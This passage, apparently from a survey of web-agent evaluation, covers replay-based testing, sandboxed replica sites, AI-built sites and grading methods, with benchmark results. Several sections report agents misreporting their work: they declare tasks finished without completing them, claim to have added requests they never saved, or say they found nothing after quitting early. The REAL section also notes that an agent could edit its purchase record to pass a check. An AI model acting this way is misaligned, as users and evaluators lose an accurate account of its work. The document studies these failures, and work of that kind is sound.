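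*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses recorded web pages to find the step that made a run fail. The software replays the recorded actions up to a chosen step and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. It then substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue on its own. As a control, it also repeats the original action at that step and lets the agent continue on its own from there.

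The placebo matters because agents are partly random, so a substituted action can look more effective than it is. Suppose an agent fails the stapler task after clicking "Next page", but succeeds in 9 out of 10 continuations when the tester substitutes sorting by price. If it also succeeds in 6 out of 10 after clicking "Next page" again, the original failure was largely bad luck, and sorting improved its chances by only 30 percentage points.

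Running every branch to the end is expensive. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reduces the cost by training a model to predict how much each action mattered, and then checking a random selection of the predictions. Each check returns twice to the saved state, tries the original action and an alternative, and finishes both branches. The estimate for an action is:

```
not checked   prediction
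checked       prediction + (measured − prediction) / q
```

Here q is the probability of checking that action. Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the measured difference is 0.6 and q is 0.25. The estimate is 0.2 three times in four and 1.8 one time in four, so it averages 0.6, the measured difference. A single estimate can be far off, as 1.8 is here, but the errors cancel over many actions. A better predictor reduces this noise, though some replays are always necessary.

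The branch can also start with a changed user message. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) gives an example in which a customer-service agent has no proof of a customer's insurance, so it escalates the case instead of cancelling the reservation. The researchers' software returns to that turn, keeps everything before the user's message, replaces the message with one that contains an insurance confirmation number, and lets the conversation continue.

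### Archives that respond

A web archive is between a saved page and a working website. It stores the code, images and JavaScript that a browser received, along with the network exchanges that delivered them. Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote software for *WARC-Bench* that replays these archives in a real browser, so the page's JavaScript still runs. An agent can open a date picker, drag a slider or scroll through a table in any order.

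Each of the 438 evaluation tasks takes a person between 1 and 20 actions. A program checks the result, for example whether a slider ends up at 4. The agent's route doesn't affect its score, so the main objection to Mind2Web doesn't apply here. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the site, and nothing reaches the real one.

An archive defines the formal loop's transition function T for everything that the page's own code can do without new data from the server. If the stapler shop sorts its results inside the page, the agent can choose any order. If sorting sends a request to the server, only the orders that someone tried during recording will work, and the replay software displays an error for the others.

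Some sites are also hard to record. Srivastava and colleagues often couldn't record sites that block robots. Addresses that contain timestamps or session numbers also need special handling during playback. They chose their 29 real websites partly because recording worked on them, so the benchmark probably under-represents the sites that do the most to block agents.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score on the 200 test tasks, all from real sites, at 64.8%. The same model scored 47.2% in a setup based on Anthropic's own computer-use agent. Models and harnesses have changed since 2025, but this gap of almost 18 points on identical archived pages shows how a frozen environment can reveal differences between harnesses.

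### Fixed collections for search agents

Recorded web pages work best for testing when the agent only reads. Searching for a document doesn't change it, so a tester can save a large collection and give the agent a tool to search it freely. Unlike the recorded path in Mind2Web, the search tool can respond to any query.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, collected saved web pages for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult research questions that agents normally answer using the live web. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue in the question. They dropped questions when the search failed or pages wouldn't download, which left 1,005. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for more where it was incomplete, and 830 questions passed.

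The collection also needed misleading documents. The team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, sent each one to a Google search service and saved up to 100 results. The final collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about 6 documents that support the answer and 76 that look relevant but don't support it.

With the documents fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the search tool and leave everything else alone. They compared BM25, a standard method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches texts by meaning. They also gave two models all the supporting documents directly, with no need to search:

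| Model | Word matching | Matching by meaning | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-5 gained 14 points from a better search tool alone. On the live web, one could easily mistake such a gain for an improvement in the model. The last column indicates that GPT-4.1 could answer nearly all the questions once it had the evidence, so most of its failures came from not finding it. Qwen3-32B was only 10 points behind in that condition, but it averaged less than one search per question when it had to find the evidence itself.

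The search tool caused some of the failures to find the evidence. It returned five results at a time and showed only the first 512 tokens of each. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer appeared only after the first 512 tokens in every document that contained it. Adding a tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Other researchers have since changed different components while keeping the same documents. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the files with terminal commands instead of a search index. *CORE* (November 2026) still uses all 830 questions and the original collection, so its conditions closely match those of the earlier work.

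This arrangement leaves out much of the web. The agent doesn't see page layouts, follow links, or encounter CAPTCHAs or changing search rankings. It also can't look up the benchmark's answers online. The collection is certain to contain the evidence for every question, while the live web might not.

The document collection is also tiny. Chen and colleagues tested whether this mattered by expanding it to 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times as many (the paper describes the increase as roughly tenfold). They concluded that the comparisons between search tools still held. The order stayed the same, but the advantage of matching by meaning fell from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B, so the size of a search tool's advantage may not carry over to a larger web. They tested only two models this way, both weak.

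In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) moved questions from several benchmarks to an independent collection of 553 million documents. Only 80 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions passed their checks, some with changes. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of these with the search tool and 52.5% without it.

Freezing the documents doesn't control for what a model already knows. Sol didn't need to search to answer more than half of the questions, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it searched well. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore recommend also running a test without search. They ran each condition only once, and they can't tell whether Sol had memorised the questions or worked out the answers from general knowledge. They also found that some answers in their source benchmarks were out of date, and warn that any fixed collection will become less like the live web over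 time.

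## How do working copies of websites run inside a sandbox?

A self-hosted shop, unlike a recorded page, stores what the agent does. An agent that orders a stapler can later find the order in the account's history and cancel it, so the tester can watch the agent make a mistake and correct it. But the tester has to undo each attempt's changes to the shop before starting the next.

### One run, from start to reset

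Testers usually run these sites in containers. A container holds a program and everything it needs, such as the site's code, database and pictures, and runs it separately from the rest of the computer. Each container starts from an image, a packaged copy of those files that stays the same whatever happens in the container. Docker is the best-known software for running containers.

In WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues give every task a fresh container. Applied to the stapler shop, their procedure would go like this:

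1. The tester's software starts a container from the shop's image and waits until the site responds.
2. The shop opens with seeded data, meaning products, prices, customers and past orders that the tester prepared in advance.
3. The software logs in as an invented customer, so the agent begins with an account and a purchase history.
4. The browser opens the shop at a fixed local address, which leads to the tester's own machine instead of a public server.
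5. The agent acts until it declares that it has finished or has used up its steps.
6. The software saves the trajectory and checks the result, partly by reading the shop's database.
7. The software returns the shop to its seeded condition.

The local address only determines where an agent starts. To keep agents on the local copies, Kerboua and colleagues also restrict the browser to the task's sites and switch off the agents' built-in web search.

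Most of their sites store the seeded data inside the image, so containers start quickly, but images can be very large. The compressed image is 49 MB for their university course site and 30 GB for their video site.

### How one task can spoil the next

In one WebArena task, the agent must find out when the customer last bought shampoo. If an agent ordered shampoo during an earlier task, the tester's stored answer will be out of date, and an agent that reads the order history carefully will fail. Leftover changes can also help an agent. If an earlier run left the £3.10 stapler in the basket, a later agent could pass the stapler task without doing anything.

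In WebArena, all tasks on a site share one container, so changes made in one task can affect later ones. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) gives the example of a pull request (a proposed code change) that remains visible on the copy of GitLab in every later task. The official advice is to reset the sites after each run of the whole benchmark. Two agents then start under the same conditions but make different changes along the way, so by the four-hundredth task they may be working on noticeably different sites.

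The problem is worse in training, where many copies of an agent often attempt the same task at once. If they share a shopping site, one copy could empty the basket that another is filling.

Each attempt can run in its own container, but this can take a lot of time and storage. *WEBSERV* found that an ordinary Docker container for WebArena's shop took 9.0 seconds to launch and used 6.78 GiB of storage. The paper's own system took 1.8 seconds and used 28 MiB.

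A method called copy-on-write saves storage. A new container shares all its data with the original, and the system copies a small block of data only when the container changes it. For example, adding a stapler to the basket changes a few blocks, and the rest of the data stays shared. Docker also avoids some copying, but it copies whole files, so a small change to a shop's database, which may be a single file of several gigabytes, can mean copying all of it.

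Copy-on-write doesn't reduce the memory that a running shop needs, which was 1.74 GiB in this system and 1.63 GiB in Docker. At 1.74 GiB each, about 590 shops would fill the test machine's 1,024 GiB of memory, so the paper's figure of more than 200 simultaneous containers is more plausible than its suggestion that one machine could support thousands. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* ran the four WebArena sites that agents can change on the same container software, and still reports frequent timeouts when many agents use the sites at once.

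### From toy pages to replicas of famous sites

The first environments of this kind, MiniWoB (2017) and its extension a year later, consist of small synthetic pages with tasks such as clicking a particular button or using a simple text editor. The pages are easy to reset, but an agent that can do these tasks may still be unable to navigate a shopping site.

WebArena (2023) replaced the toy pages with full websites. Zhou and colleagues looked through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, found four common kinds of site, and built one of each from open-source software: a shop, a discussion forum, a copy of GitLab and a system for managing an online store. They filled the sites with data from their real counterparts, added a map and a copy of Wikipedia, and wrote scripts to reset everything. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

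That GPT-4 score is now out of date. In *WEBSERV*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 50.0% of 110 tasks from a smaller version of WebArena, and an open model with 30 billion parameters reached 61.8% after training in the same environment. The trained model had presumably practised on these sites, so its score may be a weaker guide to how it would do on others.

More recent scores aren't always higher. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports 14.2% for a basic agent on all 812 tasks, and 28.2% for one that also receives a structured description of the sites. The paper uses WebArena Verified, a revised release that has audited tasks and stricter automatic checks, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). A WebArena score is therefore hard to interpret without the model, harness, set of tasks and checking method.

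Researchers can also write new tasks for the old sites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) did this with long, tedious tasks that remain compatible with WebArena.

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) uses replicas of 11 well-known sites, including Omnizon (Amazon), Staynb (Airbnb) and GoMail (Gmail). The replicas keep all prices, stock levels and dates fixed. Without fixed dates, a task about "next Friday" would have a different answer every week. Testers can add delays or errors through settings in a site's address.

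REAL's replicas are on the public internet rather than in local containers, and each one keeps its state in the agent's own browser. Agents with separate browsers therefore can't disturb each other, and visiting a special page clears the state. But Garg and colleagues give agents unrestricted access to the browser, so an agent could in principle edit the record of its purchases without buying anything.

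The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, completed 41.07% of the 112 tasks, and GPT-4o completed 14.29%. These scores are from April 2025, so they are also out of date.

### WebArena-Pro

WebArena-Pro (November 2026) provides the best evidence for current models. It has 20 applications in six areas: productivity, communication, analytics, business operations, design and media, and travel. Nine are adapted open-source programs, such as the file-storage service Nextcloud and the team chat Mattermost. Kerboua and colleagues built the other 11 with help from AI.

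Several of the applications do similar jobs in different ways. For example, Nextcloud and a custom site called MyDrive both store files but have different folders, permissions and page structures, so an agent that can use one may not be able to use the other.

Of the 300 tasks, 204 each use a single site and 96 use two or more. In one cross-site task, the agent must find a support ticket about a faulty network connection in one application, then write a page in another that summarises the ticket and names the person responsible. In 79 tasks, the agent needs information from audio or video.

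Each agent has up to 50 steps and must meet every criterion for a task to count as a success. These are the main results:

| Harness | Model | All tasks | One site | Several sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 67.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 65.7% | 55.2% |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7% | 59.8% | 46.9% |
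| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 52.9% | 37.5% |
| GenericAgent | Gemma4 31B | 30.3% | 38.2% | 13.5% |
| GenericAgent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 32.8% | 9.4% |

The top three are too close to rank. With 300 tasks, the standard error of a score near 62% is about 2.8 percentage points, so the 1.6-point difference between first and third place could easily be chance. The leaders differ more clearly in cost, which was $166 for all the tasks with Codex and $386 with Claude Code.

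The benchmark leaves out much of what agents find easy, because the team had an agent try each proposed task during construction and discarded those it solved at the first attempt. The best score of 62.3% therefore doesn't measure how often agents complete ordinary web tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro in GenericAgent scored 77.0% on a separate set of 100 easier development tasks, compared with 29.3% on the main 300.

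Every agent did worse on cross-site tasks than on single-site tasks. Kerboua and colleagues take this as a sign that agents struggle to coordinate work across applications. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent all 50 actions in the support-ticket site and never opened the other application. But the cause may be that cross-site tasks are longer and give agents more chances to fail one of the criteria. A fairer test of coordination would compare them with single-site tasks of the same length.

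Some failures would be hard to see without a working site. Kimi gathered the details for a sales order from two applications and entered them in a third, but ran out of steps before saving. Codex wrote six requested files on its own machine but didn't finish putting them into MyDrive. A tester who only compared individual clicks with a recording might have judged most of both runs correct.

### What the gap between harnesses means

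Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 29.3% of the tasks with the GenericAgent harness and 48.0% with OpenCode. The model and tasks were the same, so something about the harness and its settings probably caused most of this 19-point gap, although it is much harder to work out what.

GenericAgent is a simple harness that prompts the model to reason and then choose one browser action at a time. OpenCode, like Codex and Claude Code, is a harness for programming. It gives the model a terminal, local files, subagents and a larger set of browser tools, including one that fills in a whole form at once.

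The 50-step limit affects GenericAgent more than the programming harnesses. A single form-filling call can do the work of several GenericAgent actions, and the programming agents could make some observations without using a step. Of GenericAgent's failed runs, 52.2% had reached the limit, compared with 14.5% of those in the programming harnesses. A higher limit might therefore narrow the gap, though some of the agents that ran out of steps were probably stuck anyway.

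Kerboua and colleagues warn that differences in performance generally can't be attributed to the model or the harness alone. They note that agents given the same number of steps can still use different resources, because they differ in how many tokens they use, how often they look at the page and which other tools they have. They recommend controlled comparisons and repeated runs. Their warning applies even more strongly to comparisons such as Claude Opus 4.7 in GenericAgent with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, where both the model and the harness changed.

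A smaller experiment in *WEBSERV* removed one part of the harness's observations, the signs that an element is interactive, such as the cursor changing when a person points at a link. Without these signs, GPT-5's success rate fell from 53.3% to 40.0% on the GitLab site and from 57.1% to 37.1% on the store-management site. All four models tested did worse on all three sites, but the sizes of the drops are uncertain because each site had only a few dozen tasks.

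### Sites that AI systems build

Building realistic sites by hand takes a long time, so some researchers have language models do it. Three recent systems start from different materials and have different weaknesses:

| System | Starting point | What the AI builds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebForge | A subject area and a difficulty level | A task and the site it needs | The site has no real server |
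| VeriEnv | Screenshots of a real site | A site with a database | The hidden rules are guesses |
| AutoWebWorld | A theme and the name of a real site | A list of rules, then a site that follows them | The site may not match its rules |

WebForge, by Yuan and colleagues, uses four AI agents to create tasks and the websites for them. The first plans a task, using one model to draft ideas and another to correct them. The second builds the site, using product details, pictures and text collected from real websites. The third looks for faults and adds nuisances that most sandboxes lack, such as pop-up ads, cookie prompts and slow loading. The fourth follows the planned solution in a real browser to check that the task is possible.

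One of the paper's examples is a wedding booking. The user wants a date in May 2026 in one of the two cheaper price bands, with the white roses in full bloom, and on a Saturday if possible. The prices are on a colour-coded calendar and the flowering times are on a separate chart. Only 15 to 19 May satisfies both conditions, and the only Saturday in that period is the 16th. The agent then has to book for 80 guests with premium catering:

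```
venue                     $3,200
catering, 80 × $90        $7,200
service fee, 10%          $1,040
total                    $11,440
```

The site mentions the service fee only on its overview page, so an agent that misses it would expect to pay $10,400. After booking, the agent reports the total and a confirmation code. In tasks like this, the site can calculate the code from what the agent did, which lets the tester check a purchase without a server. A wrong booking can produce a misleading code, so the agent can't tell from the code alone that it made a mistake.

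The planner sets seven kinds of difficulty, each at one of three levels:

- the number of page changes
- the number of options to compare on a page
- the amount of form-filling
- the need to interpret images
- how hard the information is to find
- the amount of reasoning or calculation
- the risk of an irreversible action

A task counts as Level 3 overall if at least two of these are at the highest level and at least two more are at the middle level. Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model in the paper, scored 75.9% overall, with 86.4% at Level 1 and 58.0% at Level 3.

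The seven settings aren't independent, because hard tasks tend to be hard in several ways. Tasks with many page changes usually require more reasoning too (the rank correlation is 0.754), so if an agent fails on these, the tester can't easily tell which of the two caused the failure. Only 13 tasks have the highest level of risk, which is too few to support firm conclusions.

The final check approved 934 of 1,260 tasks, or 74.1%. It can detect a missing button or an impossible answer, but because it starts from the intended solution, it may miss a misleading instruction. All 14 configurations that Yuan and colleagues tested failed the same 15 of the 301 Level 1 tasks. Some of these tasks may be harder than expected, but they are worth checking for faults.

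WebForge's sites also can't reproduce anything that depends on a shared server, such as two people editing the same document or trying to book the last hotel room. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that their ranking of models broadly matches results from other benchmarks.

VeriEnv gives its sites a real database. Chae and colleagues gave a coding agent screenshots of a website and had it write the pages, the program behind them and the data. The agent then used the new site in a browser and fixed the faults it found. The process took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 per site, including creating the tasks.

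The coding agent also writes a small software library that queries the site's internal state. In one task, the agent being tested has to sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the first one. The checking program makes the same query through the library and compares the answers. The tested agent has no access to the library, so it has to use the site's pages.

The cloned websites look convincing but don't always work. Four graduate students examined a sample and rated the sites' appearance 4.7 out of 5 on average. Search worked correctly 81% of the time and filters 88%. The students judged 90% of the tasks possible, but the automatic check was correct only 76% of the time. Each student rated 15 examples, so these percentages are approximate.

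Most of the wrong verdicts came from resets. The sites generate some of their data at random, and some resets didn't preserve the random seed, the number that makes a program produce the same "random" data each time. In the stapler shop, the cheapest stapler could cost £3.10 when the tester writes the check and £3.60 when the agent visits, so the agent would fail despite reporting the right price. According to Chae and colleagues, running the checking programs again reliably detects and fixes such errors.

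Other errors could be harder to catch. Screenshots don't show a site's internal rules, such as how long a shop holds an item in a basket, so the coding agent has to invent them. If the pages and the checking library rely on the same faulty search code, both will give the same wrong answer. Chae and colleagues analysed 136 sites and found that 39 had failed to build properly, often because a startup script was missing.

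### Building a site from a list of rules

In *AutoWebWorld*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order by writing down all of a site's behaviour before building it. They describe each site as a finite state machine, a fixed list of possible states with rules for moving between them. A state consists of the current page and a few variables, such as the sort order and the contents of the basket. Each action has an effect and a precondition that must be true before the action can happen.

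Here is a small version of the stapler shop's results page:

```
START   sort: relevance    offer: not shown    basket: empty

ACTION              PRECONDITION        EFFECT
sort by price       offer not open      sort: price, offer: open
close offer         offer open          offer: closed
add mini stapler    sort: price,        basket: mini stapler
                    offer not open

GOAL    basket: mini stapler
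```

This shop has two sort orders, three conditions for the newsletter offer and two for the basket, so it has at most 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 states. A program can search them all by trying every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on. It would find that the shortest solution is to sort, close the offer and add the stapler.

The tester knows the complete transition function T before the website exists. T determines the state after every action, so whether the stapler is in the basket never has to be inferred from a screenshot.

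In the full system, one set of AI agents writes and checks the rules, and a coding agent turns them into a site. A program then replays each solution in a browser and discards any that fail, for example because a button is missing. Wu and colleagues produced 29 sites and 11,663 verified trajectories this way, at about $0.04 per trajectory.

This verification covers only the solutions that the program replayed. If a button doesn't work, the program discards the solutions that use it, but the button can remain on the site. That does little harm if the site is used to collect good training examples, but in a test, an agent might fail because it took a sensible route through the broken button. The rules can also be simpler than those of a real site. In the simplest version, an action does nothing if its precondition is false, while a real shop might show an error, log the customer out or empty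 the basket.

Wu and colleagues also tried two of the sites as a benchmark. Claude 4 Sonnet completed four of 25 tasks (16%), compared with 26.11% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live sites. The researchers conclude that the generated sites aren't trivially easier than real ones. That may be true, but 25 tasks is a small sample, and the low score could also come from longer tasks or undetected faults.

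The same uncertainty affects *WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026), in which AI agents build sites from materials such as user manuals. Manuals are a promising source because they describe rules that screenshots don't show. Agents score notably lower on the resulting 1,260 tasks than on hand-built benchmarks, which could mean the tasks are complex, some are broken, or both.

### Making things happen on a schedule

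In most of these environments, little changes unless the agent acts, but real tasks often involve waiting for a change, such as a stapler's price falling below £3. On the live web, a tester can't control when the price falls and may not know exactly when it fell.

*SentinelBench* (Kunzler Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents wait for events, using 100 tasks on 10 simulated sites, including an email service, a stock-trading site and a job board. Each task has a timed list of events. In one task, the agent has to watch the jobs page and apply if a new role mentions Kubernetes, a software tool. The simulation adds new jobs on schedule, so the tester knows when the right one will appear.

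The run follows a cycle much like WebArena-Pro's, but with a clock. The tester's software loads the initial data and the events, then starts the agent. The clock starts only when the agent's browser opens the first page, so a slow start doesn't count against the agent. As each event comes due, the server changes the database and the new information appears on the site. The agent finishes by opening a contact form to notify the user. The software then checks the database, records the time and resets the site.

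This lets the tester measure reaction time, the delay between the event and the agent's notification, and identify agents that stop watching too early. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when the simulation ends.

Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues used the benchmark to compare two ways for an agent to wait. One version of their agent had a "sleep" tool, which pauses for a chosen number of seconds before the agent looks at the page again. The other had a "wait for" tool, which checks the page's text every second and calls the model only when something new appears.

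A setting called the speed factor stretches or compresses the schedule. At 0.25, an event planned for 30 seconds happens after two minutes, and a 10-minute task can last 40 minutes. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| | Wait for | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Success, tasks of up to 10 minutes | 75% | 68% |
| Success, tasks of up to 40 minutes | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost, up to 10 minutes | $0.23 | $1.17 |
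| Median cost, up to 40 minutes | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time, up to 40 minutes | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

The agent with the sleep tool reacted faster when it succeeded, but it cost almost ten times as much on the longer tasks. It often slept for only 5 or 10 seconds at a time, and the model had to look at the page again each time it woke. It also gave up too soon more often, sometimes reporting that it had checked and found nothing when it had been told to keep watching.

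The comparison is convincing because both versions used the same model and faced the same events at the same times. But the exact numbers may not apply to real sites. The team chose the time of each target event at random, which left no pattern for an agent to learn, and a language model scheduled most of the other events. On a real job board, new posts might cluster on weekday mornings, and a good agent could learn to check more often then.

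The speed factor also changes the schedule without changing how fast the model runs. A model that takes 10 seconds to choose an action can make about three choices before an event at 30 seconds. If the tester slows the schedule to a quarter of its speed, the event happens at 120 seconds and the model can make about 12. A slower schedule therefore tests patience but also gives the agent more time to prepare. A faster one might make a capable but slow model look inattentive.

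## How does a tester know whether the agent succeeded?

An agent's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it succeeded. Garg and colleagues describe an agent that had to buy two items on their replica of Amazon. It clicked the wrong button for the second item, checked out with only one in the cart, and ended the run as if it had bought both. A tester therefore needs a separate check, and different checks can produce different results for the same run.

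### Four checks on one booking

A task from REAL makes a good example because it has two parts. The agent has to book a London flat where the customer has stayed before, for 12 to 14 December, and send the host a message that mentions the earlier stay. A tester could check the result in four ways:

| Check | What it examines | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The agent's final message | The agent reports a booking that it never saved |
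| State check | The site's stored data after the run | The agent books correctly but tells the customer the wrong dates |
| Event log | What the site recorded during the run | The agent books the flat and then cancels it |
| LLM judge | The trajectory, often with screenshots | The confirmation page looks right, but the booking starts a day late |

Answer matching can be more or less strict. *WebChoreArena*, which follows WebArena's rules, uses three methods. Depending on the method, the answer must match the expected text exactly, contain it, or have the same meaning according to a language model. An exact match would reject "12–14 Dec" when the stored answer is "12 to 14 December". The "contains" rule would accept "12 to 14 December, or possibly 13 to 15".

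Garg and colleagues use a state check for changes to the site and an LLM judge for answers to questions. For the state check, the testing software compares the data stored in the agent's browser before and after the run. In simplified form, the booking might produce this:

```
            before    after
bookings    none      London flat, 12 to 14 December
messages    none      to host: "Looking forward to
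                      staying with you again"
```

The tester specifies in advance what the difference should contain, and the agent passes only if every item matches exactly. If the task also includes a question, the judge compares the agent's answer with a rubric, a written description of what counts as correct. The agent then has to pass both checks. In 63 of the 112 tasks, the software also scores parts of the task separately, which can show that an agent booked the flat but left out the message.

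Exact matching works for dates, but an agent can mention an earlier stay to a host in many ways. An exact match would reject most of them, while a check for any message to the host would accept one about parking. *WAREX* (2025) used REAL's LLM judge because it was more accurate than the check on stored data, so checking stored data isn't always the better choice.

### Linked criteria in WebArena-Pro

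Kerboua and colleagues combine several kinds of check. People write a few criteria for each task and link the ones that depend on each other. The criteria for the booking might be:

```
A   a booking exists for the flat, 12 to 14 December
B   the host has received a message
C   the message mentions the earlier stay    (depends on B)
```

If B fails, C fails automatically, so an agent that writes a perfect draft but never sends it gets no credit for the wording. One failed criterion fails the whole task, so these links between criteria affect only the score for partial progress. Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol averaged 75.0% on that score, and its success rate was 62.3%.

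Up to three graders decide whether the agent has met a criterion:

1. A deterministic grader queries the site's data or looks for required text in the answer.
2. A heuristic grader looks for patterns in the agent's actions and the addresses it visited.
3. An LLM judge reads the trajectory and the criterion.

When only one result is acceptable, such as an exact name, the software uses only the deterministic grader. Otherwise it tries the graders in this order and stops as soon as one marks the criterion as met. Later graders can therefore pass a correct solution that the tester didn't expect, but they can't overturn a mistaken pass, so the system's errors are probably more often false passes than false failures.

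### Typed events in WebPageBench

Checking the final state usually can't show how the agent reached it. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six mock Russian-language sites whose pages record the important steps as they happen. The sites cover shopping, books, groceries, trains, hotels and personal documents.

Each record is a typed event, with a fixed name and a set of details. When an agent puts something in a basket, for example, the page records an event called "basket_add" with the item and quantity. A task lists the events it requires, and a program looks for them in the log. In one task, the agent has to buy an economy ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg. The task has seven conditions, covering the two cities, the date, the train, the tariff, the basket and the payment. An agent that picks the wrong tariff but meets the other six conditions scores 0.

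The program treats most conditions as met if any matching event occurs, regardless of order, so a booking followed by a cancellation might pass. But for quantities, it uses the last event for the item, so an agent that adds two units and then a third fails a task that asked for two.

The log also lets a tester change a page without changing the test. On the hotel site, the control for the number of guests can be a pop-up, a stepper, a drop-down menu or a row of buttons, and all four produce the same event. Of the 152 tasks, 87 are variants of this kind, and 82 of those change only one thing. If an agent completed 80% of a group of tasks with a pop-up calendar and 60% of the same tasks with a typed date, the 20-point gap would measure its sensitivity to the control. Emelyanov and colleagues have not published separate scores for the variants, so it isn't yet known which controls cause agents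 the most trouble.

They did publish how often agents declared that they had finished. The table gives the share of all tasks in which an agent did so although the log did not meet the task's conditions, for the three models that ran in all three of these harnesses:

| Harness | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | 18% | 41% | 27% |
| browser-use | 28% | 29% | 21% |
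| OpenHands | 1% | 3% | 1% |

In OpenManus, GPT-5.6-luna declared all 152 tasks finished but had completed only 90 (59%). In a fourth harness, Ouroboros with a fresh memory for each task, the same model completed 80% of tasks. In 7% of tasks, it declared the task finished but its completion was not confirmed.

OpenHands produced few false declarations, but its agents were not better at the tasks. Gemini completed 57% of them in OpenHands and 82% in OpenManus. Gemini also ended 18 of its 87 successful OpenHands runs without declaring that it had finished, so a tester who relied on the declaration would have missed those 18 successes.

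The gaps in these figures are far too large for a tester to treat "finished" as "succeeded", even though each combination of model and harness ran only once. The figures don't necessarily measure dishonesty or even overconfidence, because the signal is often just the action that ends a run, such as "done" in browser-use. An agent might use it after explaining that it couldn't complete the task.

### Records and repeated success in ThinkingBox

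A tester can also grade an agent without a website by checking the records that a website would normally store. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the reservation and says that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, which the customer would discover at check-in.

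ThinkingBox has no browser. The agent reads and changes records through software tools and talks to a simulated customer, played by GPT-5.4-mini. Each attempt runs in its own session with fresh copies of the tools and data. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected one. A missing update, a change to the wrong booking or a duplicate ticket counts as a failure. The order of the agent's steps doesn't matter because, as Microsoft points out, an agent might sensibly read the support ticket first or retry a failed lookup.

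*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes 507 tasks covering retail, hotels, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. In 30 tasks, an LLM judge also answers a narrow question about the agent's final message, such as whether it warned that a quiet room wasn't guaranteed. In the other 477, the message doesn't affect the result, so an agent could update the right record, misreport what it did and still pass. Each task also has only one acceptable final state, which rules out jobs with several defensible outcomes.

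The researchers ran every model 20 times on each task:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The first two models are almost level on average, but Opus 5 is much more consistent. If every attempt at every task had an independent 66.5% chance of success, Opus 5 would complete about 0.03% of tasks in all 20 attempts (0.665²⁰). It actually completed 47.5% of them every time, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks it almost always completes. GPT-5.4's successes are more spread out. It completed 91% of the tasks at least once but only a quarter of them every time.

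The two models may be about equally useful to someone who can check the result and try again, but the last column matters much more to a company that lets an agent change bookings unsupervised.

On average across the models, 79.9% of failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. Another 10.3% ended with a wrong change to the records. The customer in these runs was patient and had a fixed goal, but real customers may misremember a booking number or change their minds.

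### When the test is wrong

An automatic checker sometimes fails a run in which the agent succeeded. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four configurations, and people then reviewed the runs that the checker had failed. The reviewers found 47 successes, which raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Some answers were right but in the wrong format. In other runs, the checker missed a real change to the site, or the agent reached the right result but ended the run in a way that the checker didn't accept.

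These errors also distorted a comparison of step limits. In one configuration, raising the limit from 15 to 25 seemed to reduce completed tasks from 49 to 43, but after the review the counts were 58 and 57. The reviewers looked only for wrongly failed runs, so any wrongly passed runs are still in the totals.

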